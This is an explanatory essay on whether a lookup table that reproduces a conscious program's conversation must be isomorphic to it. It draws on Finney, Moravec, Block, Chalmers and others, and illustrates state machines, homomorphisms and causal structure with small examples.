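# Must a lookup table that behaves exactly like a conscious program be isomorphic to it?

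## The program, the table and the question

The humongous lookup table is an imaginary machine, used in the philosophy of mind, that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Somebody takes a program that converses as a person does, runs it through every possible conversation, and stores each reply with the conversation that led to it. The finished table answers exactly as the program would, but it only searches a list. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly used the device to ask whether good conversation proves intelligence. In July 1999, Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, set out a narrower puzzle on a mailing list, which arises if the original program was conscious. He reported that the roboticist Hans Moravec took the table to be isomorphic to the program (the same in structure, however different it looks) and therefore just as conscious. Finney thought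 the isomorphism possible but doubted that anything guarantees it.

### How the table works

*Re: Implementation* (Finney, 1999) describes making the table by putting every possible conversation to a conscious program and recording its reply at each point. Limiting each conversation to 100 years keeps the number of entries finite. Each entry has an index, which is the whole conversation so far, and a response. In Finney's sample entry, the index is a conversation in which the machine introduces itself as Martha, a visitor wonders whether Martha is conscious, Martha admits to wondering the same thing, and the visitor asks, "So, are you?" The response is "As far as I can tell, I am!"

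The routine that runs the table is very short. It adds the visitor's latest remark to the record of the conversation, finds the entry whose index matches that record, and prints the response. Each reply takes one lookup, and no step depends on what the remark means.

The index can be shorter than Finney made it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that if the program is deterministic, its earlier replies follow from what the visitor typed, so the index can leave them out. Martha's entry then needs only the visitor's two remarks, and a history in this sense is only a sequence of inputs. McDermott also attaches timings to the stored replies, because a person takes longer over a hard sum than an easy one, and a table that answered both at the same speed could be told apart from a person.

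The same information can be arranged as a branching tree. The starting point has one branch for every remark the visitor might make. Each branch carries the program's single reply, then splits again for every possible next remark. A machine that uses the tree doesn't have to search it, because it keeps its place, and that place records everything the visitor has said. Moravec (1991) made this observation in *Re: Turing Test* and calculated that with 1,000 questions of 1,000 bits each, the tree has 2^1,000,000 nodes, but a machine needs only a million bits of memory to keep its place in it.

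The tree could not exist in the known universe. McDermott allows the visitor 500 characters per turn, confines most of the words to a dictionary of 10,000, and still counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the smallest units of volume physicists use. For an hour of about fifty exchanges, he gives a total of about 10^17,500 nodes, though his own figure for one turn, multiplied out, comes nearer to 10^18,350. The tree's size doesn't count against the thought experiment, which concerns what a conscious system has to be like, not what anyone could build. The time limit does matter, because a finite table covers histories only up to some maximum length, its *horizon*, and has no replies beyond it.

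### States, behaviour and sameness of structure

Comparing a program with a table requires describing both in the same terms, and the theory of computation does this by treating each as a *state machine*. A state machine has a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each input, and a rule that gives the output.

Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), has a good small example. A wheel with three positions clicks round by a third of a turn every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel stands at position 3. The positions are the states, the lever supplies the input, and the lamp is the output. Here are the wheel's rules in full, with "run" for a second in which the lever leaves the wheel free and "hold" for one in which it stops it:

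| Position now | Input: run | Input: hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2, lamp dark | stay at 1, lamp dark |
| 2 | go to 3, lamp lights | stay at 2, lamp dark |
| 3 | go to 1, lamp dark | stay at 3, lamp lights |

The *behaviour* of a machine is the function that maps each possible input history to the output that follows it. If the wheel starts at position 1, the lamp is on exactly when the number of runs so far leaves a remainder of two when divided by three. Someone who watched only the lamp and the lever could learn this rule without learning that there was a wheel.

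Two machines are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same output after every possible history. PlanetMath's *equivalent machines* formally defines two states as equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are then behaviourally equivalent if their starting states are equivalent.

Behavioural equivalence is weaker than sameness of structure, and three bedside lamps show the difference. Each has one push button.

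Lamp A has a mechanical latch with two states, "off" and "on". It starts in the "off" state, and each press of the button moves it to the other state. Lamp B does the same job with an electronic memory cell that holds a 0 or a 1. If we pair "off" with 0 and "on" with 1, the starting states match, a press has the same effect, and the bulb glows in the same states. This pairing is an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one matching of all the states of two machines that preserves starting state, transitions and outputs. The lamps are isomorphic even though they are made of different materials.

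Lamp C has three states: never used, on, and off again. It starts in "never used". The first press turns it on, the next moves it to "off again", and after that it alternates between on and "off again". A person pressing the button could not tell C from A, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. They are not isomorphic, because three states cannot be paired one-to-one with two. But if we map both of C's dark states to A's off state, and C's on state to A's on state, then C's state maps to A's after any series of presses. Such a mapping is a *homomorphism*, which preserves starting state, transitions and outputs but may send several states to one.

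In symbols, write δ(s, a) for the state that follows state s on input a, and λ(s, a) for the output given on that step; primes mark the second machine. A mapping h from the states of the first machine to those of the second is a homomorphism if it sends starting state to starting state and if, for every s and a,

h(δ(s, a)) = δ′(h(s), a) and λ(s, a) = λ′(h(s), a).

The left-hand equation requires that taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then taking the step. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, homomorphism of* also allows the mapping to rename inputs and outputs. A program and its table accept the same remarks and print the same replies, so the mapping only needs to match their states.

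The mapping works from C to A but not from A to C, because A's single off state cannot correspond to both "never used" at the start and "off again" after two presses. C records whether anyone has ever pressed its button, but pressing the button never reveals this record. Finney's doubt about the conscious program is similar, since the program might have private thoughts that its behavior never reveals.

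### Two kinds of lookup table

The phrase "lookup table" covers two things that are easy to confuse, and the puzzle concerns only one of them. The rules for Turing's wheel, set out above, form a *transition table*, which stores the next state and the output for each internal state and input. A *history table* stores one reply for every possible history of inputs up to the horizon. For the same wheel, started at position 1 and with a horizon of two seconds, the history table reads:

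| Inputs so far | Lamp |
|---|---|
| run | dark |
| hold | dark |
| run, run | lit |
| run, hold | dark |
| hold, run | dark |
| hold, hold | dark |

Both tables happen to have six entries. The history table would need 14 entries for a horizon of three seconds and 2,097,150 for twenty seconds. The transition table needs only six entries for a run of any length.

The more important difference is in what the entries contain. The transition table lists positions 1, 2 and 3 and how each leads to the next, so a computer that works through it step by step goes through states that match the wheel's own. Turing relied on this when he argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine of this kind, given its table. Whoever writes a transition table for a conscious program puts the program's states and transitions into it, so they are clearly there, even if someone doubts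 that a computer following the table would be conscious.

The history table records the wheel's behaviour up to the horizon, but not its positions. If the table contains the wheel's structure at all, someone has to recover it from the pattern of inputs and outputs, and Finney questioned whether that is always possible. The puzzle therefore arises only for the history table, and "the table" without further description means that kind.

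Size does not distinguish a transition table from a history table. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 possible states, or roughly 10^50,000. A transition table for that early machine would be far larger than McDermott's history table for an hour of conversation.

An isomorphism matches the states of two machines. The question applies to the list because the list and its lookup routine together make up a state machine. Its states are the histories. It starts at the empty history, and each new remark takes it to a history one remark longer. McDermott describes the tree form as a simple finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left. He adds that this is less peculiar than it sounds, since a computer running a full model of a person for an hour would almost certainly never repeat a state either.

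### What the puzzle takes for granted

The thought experiment assumes a conscious program, and nobody in the debate tries to prove that such a program could exist. For a reader who believes that no program could be conscious, the question is already settled, because the table would be unconscious for the same reason. McDermott assumes less than Finney does. He assumes only that a computer model might capture beliefs, memories and the other workings of a human mind, and he sets felt experience aside. His arguments therefore bear directly on whether the table thinks, but they apply to consciousness only with a further premise.

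The program is also deterministic and always begins from the same starting state. Otherwise the same history could lead to different replies, and the table could not list a single reply for each history. This restriction matters little, because a program that needs chance can use a list of random digits fixed in advance. As McDermott puts it, the dice then fall when the program is constructed, not when it runs. Turing had already noted that an observer cannot normally tell a machine with a random element from one that uses, say, the digits of π.

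The program runs on a computer, so it has definite states and definite steps between them, as the definition of a state machine requires. It receives nothing from the world except typed remarks, so the history contains everything that could influence its next reply. A program that could also hear a passing aeroplane might answer the same remarks differently on different days.

### From Turing's test to the mailing lists

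Turing's paper proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The lookup table was an early objection to this test. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out, in their preface to the collection *Automata Studies*, that a machine with a stored response to every possible stimulus would meet Turing's criterion without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. McDermott quotes their line that a definition of thinking had to involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) developed the objection into a full argument that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one was intelligent.

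The table then became a popular topic online. Moravec and McDermott argued about it in May 1991 on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. It came up on the Extropians mailing list in February 1997, where Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI*, already called it an "old puzzle". It came up again on the Everything List in July 1999, in the message that set out Moravec's isomorphism and Finney's doubt.

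By then most people who thought a program could have a mind were functionalists of some kind. Functionalism, as standardly stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), is the view that a mental state's type depends on its role in the system it belongs to, not on what it is made of. Under input-output functionalism, only the system's behaviour matters, so the table must have whatever mind the program has. Functionalism about inner organisation also requires the right causal relations among the states between input and output, which the table may or may not have.

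### Three questions

Moravec's position, as Finney reported it, runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the table has the program's structure is a question in the theory of computation. It has a definite answer once it is clear what counts as a state of each machine, and answering it doesn't require a view about consciousness.

The theory of computation is not enough to determine whether the table is conscious. An input-output functionalist can say that it is without considering its structure. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue can also ignore structure and say that it is not, though on that view the program was never conscious either.

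For a functionalist about inner organisation, a true isomorphism would come close to showing that the table is conscious, provided that the matched states cause one another in the table as they do in the program. A failure of isomorphism would do much less to show that the table is not conscious. Lamps A and C are not isomorphic, yet they differ only in a record that never affects the light. Two conscious programs might differ in some equally inconsequential way. One would also have to show that consciousness requires the structure the table lacks before concluding that the table is not conscious.

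## Moravec's case that the table and the program are the same

In a message of 27 July 1999, Finney set out his understanding of Moravec's position. The program determines the table, because the table is only a record of the program's replies. The table also holds so much information that it should be possible to work out the program from it. Finney took these mappings in both directions to be what mathematicians call an isomorphism.

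Suppose a post office charges £2 for a parcel plus 50p for each kilogram. One clerk works out each price from this rule. Another looks it up on a printed sheet that lists the price of every parcel from 1 to 30 kilograms. A person could make the sheet from the rule or work out the rule from the sheet. The sheet replaces almost all of the first clerk's procedure with data.

On Moravec's view, as Finney reported it, the conscious program and its lookup table carry out essentially the same calculation. The program is complex and works on simple data structures, while the table is a complex data structure that a simple program searches. This answers the most natural reason for thinking that the table is not conscious, which is that its lookup routine is too simple. The routine is simple, but that objection overlooks the data, which contains all the complexity.

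The argument depends mostly on the second mapping, which Finney described in two ways that are not equivalent. He wrote first of reconstructing the original program, then of deducing the details of a program that *could* have created the table. The difference matters because the postage sheet, for example, would be the same whether the first clerk multiplies 50p by the weight or adds it once per kilogram. Finney's own doubt, that a program might keep some of its thoughts secret, is about the original program.

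Finney's mappings also don't establish an isomorphism of state machines, because they take a whole program to a whole table and back, whereas an isomorphism has to match the two machines state by state. Recovering the rule from the sheet does not by itself show that the clerk with the sheet goes through the same steps as the clerk with the rule.

### Both halves in Moravec's own words

The word "isomorphic" comes from Finney's report. When Moravec posted in the same thread six days later, he didn't use the word or comment on Finney's summary. But he had already published something close to each half of the argument.

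In Moravec's 1991 post, the conversation tree holds everything that one individual could ever think or say in response, though "in a very uncompact, but theoretically accessible, way". In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), he wrote that any interactive mechanism, even a robot or a human, can count mathematically as a compact encoding of a script with responses for all possible input histories. On this view, the table is a much longer encoding of the person. The phrase "theoretically accessible" is the nearest he came to claiming that someone could recover the person from the table, and he gave no method.

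The 1991 post answered McDermott, who had objected that many remarks have no suitable reply that could be fixed in advance, such as "What time is it?" or a visitor's question about whether the machine heard a sonic boom. Moravec's solution was to have the machine open the conversation by complaining about how quiet it is in its impenetrable bunker, with a teletype as its only link to the outside, so that nobody could expect it to have heard anything.

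He also described a machine with eyes and ears, built on the same principle. Its place in the tree would again serve as its memory, but a million bits would no longer be enough. If its senses deliver a megabit every second, it needs another megabit of memory for each second it runs. Moravec put this at under 100 gigabits a day and 2,000 terabits for a lifetime, which at that rate is about 63 years. He added that some nodes of the tree could merge if the machine could forget some of this input.

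Moravec concluded that a tree covering a lifetime of responses would be as intelligent as a human. He did not mention consciousness in that post, but by 1999 he had extended the claim to it.

### A tree that keeps time

On 2 August 1999, Moravec replied to Gilles Henri, a member of the Everything List who had asked whether such a table has any knowledge of time. The simple version has none, because it strings the visitor's remarks together without recording the pauses. Adding a timestamp to each remark helps, but the table still can't break a long silence by asking whether anybody is there, since it produces output only when someone types.

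Moravec's solution was to run the table from a clock. At each tick, perhaps once a millisecond, the table receives either one character or a special symbol for silence, and it outputs one character or silence. Every node of the tree has 256 branches, one for each possible input. One node is active at a time, and each tick moves the activity one level deeper, along the branch that matches the input. A thoughtful pause before a reply is a run of nodes that output silence.

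A century contains about 3 × 10^12 milliseconds, so the tree has 256^(3 × 10^12) nodes at its deepest level. Since 256 is about 10^2.41, that is about 10^(7.2 × 10^12) nodes, which Moravec rounded to 10^(10^13). The machine needs far less memory to keep its place in the tree. Each tick adds eight bits, so a century takes 2.4 × 10^13 bits, or three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The tree can also be flattened into one long string of output characters, where each character's position represents the input history that leads to it. Every such table has the same branches, so the table for Martha and the table for someone quite unlike her differ only in their output characters. Moravec therefore held that the pattern of output letters "makes the HLUT [humongous lookup table] who it is." He wrote that the contents make it a conscious being if they encode coherent, intelligent and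 appropriate conversations that exhibit memory, learning and feelings.

This is a bolder claim than the one in Finney's report, where the table was conscious because it matched a conscious program. Moravec doesn't mention the program here, and a string with the right contents would be conscious even if it had come about by chance. It also follows that two programs that gave the same replies to everything would correspond to a single being, whatever went on inside them.

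The next day, Finney suggested that a table could stand in for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by using the contents of the input tape as its index. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, replied that no finite table can compute even the factorial function for every number. Such a table matches the machine up to the largest input it covers and is wrong for almost every input beyond that. But he did not think this made the table a zombie, something that acts like a person but has no experience. If a neuroscientist told him that a friend had a table in place of a normal brain, he would only want to know how big the table was, because its size would determine how much time they had left together.

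### Finney's argument from the index

Critics of the table often say that nothing happens inside it. Lee Corbin argued this on the Extropians list in March 2001. He said that when you spend five happy minutes with a friend, your laughter is accompanied by a great deal of information flow in your head, but if a table runs the friend, the friend's side has only an almost random sequence of lookups.

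Finney disagreed, arguing that the index into the table, written as a binary address, presumably carries as much information as a person's brain. He added that each change in the index depends on experience and is "every bit as causal" as the moment-to-moment changes in a brain. Two days later Corbin wrote that Finney's argument might be a devastating critique of nearly everything he himself had said about lookup tables.

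Moravec's argument improves on the picture of the table as a static list. A clocked table that has been running for a year has an active node that it could have reached only through that year's exact history, and its next output depends on that node. But the node's address contains only information about what the visitor typed. Since every table has the same branches, Martha's table and a stranger's table would be at the same address after the same remarks. The information that makes the machine Martha rather than the stranger is therefore in the string, not in the address.

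The comparison with a brain also fails early in a conversation. After the first second, the clocked table can have reached at most 256^1,000 places, which is one kilobyte of information. Martha's program has all her memories before anyone types. So if the table matches her mind at that point, nearly all of the match must come from the stored replies, most of which the machine will never read. Each step also updates the index in the same way for every table, by appending the latest character. A sharp remark therefore changes the addresses for an anxious person and a calm one identically, even though it would affect the two people differently. Finney's argument works best for the index and the string together, but the string doesn't change.

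Finney did not claim to have shown that the table is conscious. Earlier, in 1997, he had held a rival view, comparing the table to his telephone, which also produces perfect English in conversation. Nobody thinks the telephone is intelligent, because the mind is at the other end of the line. In the same way, he suggested, a visitor to the table is really talking to the program that made it, through a channel into the past, so the mind behind the replies isn't in the table.

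In *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, Corbin (2001) returned to the problem in April and asked whether he had been wrong for twenty years. He replied with a thought experiment about playback. A giant board of lights runs the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose patterns change by simple local rules and can carry out any computation. Circuits under the board work out each new pattern from the last, and by hypothesis the patterns make up a conscious being. A mechanical arm then replaces the circuits and lays down prepared pictures of the patterns in order. The board looks the same, but Corbin thought the conscious being was gone. He admitted that this did not address the complete table, which has an answer ready for every input.

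Anders Sandberg pointed out that something would have to guide the arm and keep a representation of the complex state. This is true of the complete table, where the right picture depends on everything that has happened so far, but not of a single recording, where the arm just takes the next picture.

Finney made the same distinction using a criterion from the philosopher David Chalmers. A system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, which generally means handling any possible data as the abstract program would. A playback fails because it has only one branch. Finney thought the huge table passes, since it represents the full complexity of the program. Corbin replied that turning a state into an address and fetching the next one is not the tight causal computation Chalmers had in mind. They disagree about what "structure" means. The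 table responds correctly to every input, as Finney said, but this shows only that its behaviour is right, and Chalmers's criterion is about what happens between input and output.

### Why should the algorithm matter?

Moravec's supporters can also ask their opponents to explain why, if consciousness is a matter of computation, one way of computing the replies would produce it and another would not. *The conscious tape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem without claiming to solve it. It starts from a remark by William Rapaport, who held that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm computes it, but denied that this is the same as saying that cognition is computation.

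Suppose first that consciousness is something that gets computed. Then only the output matters, whichever algorithm produces it. But a tape can hold that output as a fixed record. The author counts two things as having the same information if an observer can translate each into the other. This is very close to the two-way mapping Finney described. By that standard, the tape has everything the running machine produced, so it is conscious.

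If consciousness is instead the computing itself, then the method matters, which fits common sense better. But the author argues that a computational analysis will never show that one algorithm for a series of outputs has an extra effect that another lacks. For example, using an unnecessarily powerful grammar to match a simple pattern doesn't make the match any more special. Analyses of the process measure things like running time or the number of bits erased, but neither seems a likely basis for consciousness, and the author admits to being stuck.

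The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. The post says that what counts is output "or internal representational state", and a program and its table may differ in their internal states. The theory of computation already distinguishes between machines that are behaviourally equivalent but not isomorphic, such as a lamp with two states and a lamp with three. But only a theory of mind could establish whether that difference matters to consciousness.

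One commenter under the post was reluctant to call a tape conscious if it held only a small end result, such as a chess computer's move, but lost that reluctance after imagining a second tape that held the entire history of the machine's computation. The commenter called this second tape and the working machine "isomorphic mathematical objects". Another commenter objected that a full log of a program's run is not the program. Whoever is right, the history table is more like the first tape, because it keeps only the replies in each conversation, though it covers vastly more conversations than a log of one run.

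### Minds in rocks

Moravec had a more general reason for ignoring how a machine arrives at its replies. He thought a mind consists of abstract relations, which exist whether or not any particular machine encodes them. He called this the Platonic position, after Plato's belief that numbers and shapes are as real as physical objects.

Moravec reached this view by thinking about computer simulation. A simulated world can run on any suitable computer, fast or slow, with its numbers stored as charges on a chip or marks on a tape. An outside observer needs a translation to see what is going on, but the inhabitants don't. In *Existence as Ascription* (Moravec 1999), an experimenter builds a conscious program that lives in a virtual world, along with a translating box for talking to it. He dies on the way home and the box is destroyed with him, but the computer keeps running. Years later, someone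 finds his notes, builds a new box, and hears a long story from the program about its life since then. Moravec concluded that the program had been its own observer all along.

Some translations are quick and others would take an impossibly large computer, but Moravec saw no obvious cutoff, so he accepted every translation that is mathematically possible. One such translation is a codebook that lists a scene for each successive state of a process. Such a codebook exists for any process. With the right one, a ticking clock can be read as the history of a whole world, and the jostling atoms of a rock can be read as the workings of a complex, self-aware mind.

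Moravec accepted that a rock is "a perfectly good implementation" of any self-contained computation, in a message that Jesse Mazer, another member of the Everything List, quoted in February 2001. He also accepted that every mechanism, including the human brain, can be interpreted as mindless. In *Interpretations, subjectivity* (Moravec 1999), an alien engineer scans a person atom by atom and predicts everything the person will do from mechanics alone. The alien would laugh at the suggestion that it needed to consider feelings.

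If minds exist whatever we do, hurting a person or a feeling robot creates no more suffering than choosing a cruel action in an interactive book. Moravec saw this problem and replied that cruelty to people is still worse, because its consequences spread irreversibly into the world the cruel person has to live in. His reason for avoiding cruelty leaves out the victim's pain. Max More, reporting a conversation with him in February 1997, wrote that Moravec had come to think it pointless to freeze the dead for later revival or to copy minds into computers, since a sufficiently clever interpretation could find a mind in a wall or a coffee cup.

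Moravec's own comparison with a library of every possible book raises another difficulty. Such a library contains no information, because finding a particular book takes as much effort as writing it. Likewise, someone who wants to get Martha's thoughts from the rock has to put them in the codebook first.

### Whether the table needs the rock

The two-way argument is hard to reconcile with the Platonic one. The two-way argument depends on how much information the table contains. But if a rock, which contains no information about Martha, can still be Martha under a suitable codebook, then the table's immense store of replies is irrelevant. Platonism would make the table conscious, but only in the sense that it makes everything conscious.

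A functionalist can count the table as conscious but not the rock by allowing only translations that someone fixes beforehand and that work for anything the visitor might type. The rock's codebook covers only one scripted history. If the visitor had typed something else, the rock's atoms would have moved just as before, while the table would have given a different and appropriate reply. The table also replies in plain letters, so nobody needs a codebook to read it. Marchal in effect took this position. He was willing to treat a friend with a table for a brain as a person, but he likened a machine that could not have responded to other inputs to a teddy bear, and could not see what it would mean to call such a machine conscious. He was not an ordinary functionalist, however, because he too thought that consciousness belongs to something abstract and not to a physical computation.

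This works for the table's replies, but its thoughts are harder to recover. Suppose someone wants to know, from the active node, what Martha privately thinks of the last remark. The obvious method is to run the original program on the inputs that lead to that node. But then the translation contains the program, and the thinking happens in the translation. Mazer had this worry about the clock. He wrote that if you wanted to converse with a mind in its ticks, you would end up reproducing that mind's causal structure in whatever did the translating. The case for the table is much stronger than the case for the clock, because the table keeps the history that the program would need. Still, anyone who denies that a rock has a mind because its codebook does all the computing should also be uneasy about running the program to find the table's thoughts.

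Moravec avoided this problem by setting aside questions about inner states. In the message that Mazer quoted, he wrote that there is no reason to fret about the internal implementation as long as the interaction continues, and that the implementation is a matter between the machine and its maker. A week earlier he had advised Mazer to choose whichever interpretation gave the most effective interaction. By that rule, it makes sense to treat the table as a person and the rock as a rock. The case for treating the table as a person then depends only on its conversation, and doesn't require a mind in every rock or a way to recover the program from the table.

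Mazer thought this was close to behaviourism, the view that a mind is nothing more than what it does or is disposed to do. He considered a table that could simulate only ten seconds of conversation with him. It would say whatever he would have said, but he thought it would almost certainly not have his experience, because far more goes on in his mind in ten seconds than he could put into words.

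## Why many hold that the table is not conscious

Mazer objected to the ten-second table because of what it lacked inside. Most people who deny that a lookup table could be conscious also argue from how it works. Many of them add that any mind the visitor meets belongs to the program or the people who filled in the entries. The two arguments are independent, because the first applies wherever the table came from, while the second applies only if its replies had an author.

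### Block's string-searcher

Ned Block wrote *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to refute the view that intelligence is just the ability to behave intelligently. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, so a slow-witted person also counts as intelligent.

Block first put the view he opposed in its strongest form. Turing's test depends on a judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Block therefore replaced the judge with the assumption that someone could define a sensible reply. He took his opponent to hold that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. The definition refers to a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever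 one playing dumb, is still intelligent without giving sensible replies.

Before Block, a standard argument against behaviourism appealed to perfect actors, who could hide all signs of pain they felt or show every sign of pain they didn't feel. But it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent, so Block needed a case without a pretender.

In Block's example, programmers list every string of sentences that somebody could type within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what his Aunt Bertha would type. A visitor types sentence A. The machine picks at random one of the strings that begin with A and types its second sentence, B. The visitor types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C, and so on. Block also described a tree version with one reply to each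 remark. That version works like Finney's table, except that people wrote the entries instead of recording them from a program.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block called psychologism.

Block used the example of a pun to answer the objection that every computer owes its cleverness to its programmers. If his machine makes a pun, the whole exchange is already on the tape, and the programmers can say which colleague thought of it. A machine that could learn and solve problems would make puns that nobody had put there. He also described Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so the games are no evidence that Jones can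 play.

Block's considered argument is about how the machine works, although his most quoted line is about its programmers. The Jones case makes it sound as if the machine's fault is that it repeats other people's thoughts, but Block corrected this in a footnote. A string-searcher that came into existence by cosmic accident would repeat nobody's thoughts, yet it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

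He wrote that the processing lacks a kind of "richness", perhaps connected with general principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He argued that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better definition. That is fair, but it relies on everyone agreeing that paper clips are not alive, and there is no such agreement about the table. Moravec thought it had a mind, and McDermott thinks it might be only an optimised version of an intelligent program.

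Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, suggested a more definite condition, that an intelligent system must give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. The table fails this condition. Block replied that a condition on search is a condition on inner processing, which was his point. He added that human minds may only postpone the explosion for long enough, rather than avoid it. It is also hard to see why using so much memory should prevent a machine from feeling anything.

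### From thought to consciousness

Block's argument is about thought. He did write in another footnote that his machine has no mental states, which would mean it has no conscious ones. But he argued from simple processing to a lack of reason, and a creature can have experiences without much reason, as a newborn baby does when it feels pain. To extend his argument to consciousness, one has to add that experience also depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and that looking up entries is not enough for experience.

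The example of the perfect actors shows that behaviour does not determine which experiences a person has. The table's critics believe something stronger, that the behaviour could occur without any experience at all. The example doesn't establish this, because an actor who fakes pain is still conscious.

Functionalists who think a system's inner organisation matters can agree with Block about the table, but he wanted his paper to encourage doubts about functionalism. He considered a computer that predicts what you will do by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that applies a complete theory of your psychology. He thought both were arguably unintelligent, since working out what a person would think isn't obviously the same as thinking it. Finney's conscious program could well work in one of these ways. If it does, and if Block's doubt is sound, the program was never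 conscious and the question about its table doesn't arise.

Block admitted that this part of his case was incomplete. He also wrote in his notes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that we can justifiably deny that others are because their states don't cause one another in the way our mental states do. That standard could distinguish a program from its table.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, in an imaginary debate about a giant lookup table, the "GLUT" of the title. A defender of the table asks why levers and rolling balls can't be conscious if the ion channels in a brain can. A functionalist replies that nothing is wrong with levers, but that the table has "the wrong pattern of levers", with none that form beliefs about beliefs, for example, or model the system itself.

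### Parts that act on one another

David Chalmers gave a much more exact account of such a pattern in a paper he wrote in 1993, *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012). His criterion, which Finney later used on the mailing list, is that a physical system implements a state machine if we can map its physical states to the machine's states so that the transitions match. Whenever the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, it must reliably go into a state that maps to whatever follows S on input I. "Reliably" means that the match must hold even for inputs that never arrive.

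Under this definition, the table counts as implementing the program. Chalmers (1996) explained why in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that a rock implements every state machine that takes no input. A rock does not implement a machine that takes input, but a system does if it behaves correctly and keeps a record of every input so far. Each possible record can stand for the state the program would be in after those inputs. When another input arrives, the record grows, and the state it stands for changes just as the program's state would.

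The definition can give odd results. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number you give it, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If you add to the first machine a log of its inputs and a dial to stand for any states it could not otherwise reach, then by the definition it is testing for primes. Chalmers found this counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for simple state machines.

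The history table has a built-in log of inputs, so it implements the conscious program, at least up to its horizon. Chalmers was unsure whether a finite table should count, since its transitions fail at the horizon, but he asked whether the same problem applies to a human being with a finite lifetime. The mapping from the table to the program is a homomorphism, like the one from the three-state lamp to the two-state lamp. It is not an isomorphism because many histories can lead to the same program state.

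He also noticed a shorter argument with the same result. Any two state machines with the same behaviour both implement the same simpler machine, which also has that behaviour. If a mind comes from implementing the simpler machine, and all other detail is irrelevant, then systems that behave alike have the same mind, and functionalism becomes a kind of behaviourism. To avoid this, a functionalist must either say that the extra detail matters or find a better way to describe minds than as simple state machines.

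Chalmers proposed a better description, the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its state is a list of values, one for each component, just as a brain's state consists of the states of its neurons. Each component has its own rule for determining its next value, which may depend on the other components and on the input. A physical system that implements the automaton must have a distinct region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right next combination.

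We can see what this adds by comparing three devices that ring a bell on every fourth press of a button. The first is a counter with two wheels, each showing 0 or 1 and starting at 0. Every press turns the right wheel, and also turns the left wheel, but only if the right wheel was showing 1.

| Left, right before the press | Left, right after the press | Bell |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | silent |
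| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | silent |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | silent |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | rings |

If L and R are the positions of the left and right wheels before a press, and L′ and R′ are their positions after it, then R′ = 1 − R, while L′ = 1 − L if R = 1 and L′ = L if R = 0. The wheels are separate components, so you can turn one by hand without moving the other, but the right wheel's position affects what the left wheel does at the next press. For example, if both show 0 and you turn the right wheel to 1, the next press will move the left wheel, which would otherwise have stayed at 0.

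A single dial with four positions could replace the wheels. Each press moves it one place, and the bell rings when it returns to the start. This dial is isomorphic to the counter, because its positions can be paired with the four rows of the table so that every press and every ring matches. But the dial has no left or right wheel. We could say that it is in a "left wheel 0" state in its first two positions, though that only describes where the whole dial is. Chalmers required separate regions because otherwise anything that implemented a machine's overall states would automatically count as implementing its components.

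A functionalist of Chalmers's kind could accept Moravec's isomorphism and still deny that the table is conscious. An isomorphism matches whole states, but it doesn't guarantee that the two machines have matching parts or that those parts affect one another in the same way.

The third device is a history table. Each second, it adds "press" or "wait" to its record and then looks up whether to ring. From a record with three presses, we can work out that both of the counter's wheels would be showing 1. But no part of the record is the right wheel, because changing one press to a wait changes only the right wheel's value if the record has three presses, but changes both wheels' values if it has two. The right wheel's value also never acts on the left wheel's, because the table adds each input to the end of the record in the same way whatever the record contains, and one indexed lookup replaces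 all the interaction between the wheels.

The table could be indexed more compactly by the number of presses, written in binary. The last two digits of that number would behave exactly like the wheels. But the machine would have to add one to the number at each press, carrying digits as it went, which is how the counter works. The wheels' structure would then come from the counter someone had built to run the index.

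Chalmers argued that a mind depends on how a system's parts causally affect one another, and that anything with the same causal pattern would have the same mind, whatever it was made of. He supported this with imagined cases in which silicon chips gradually replace a brain's neurons. He also calculated that the pattern could be demanding even for a system with only 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, because at least 10^1000 combinations must each lead to the right next one.

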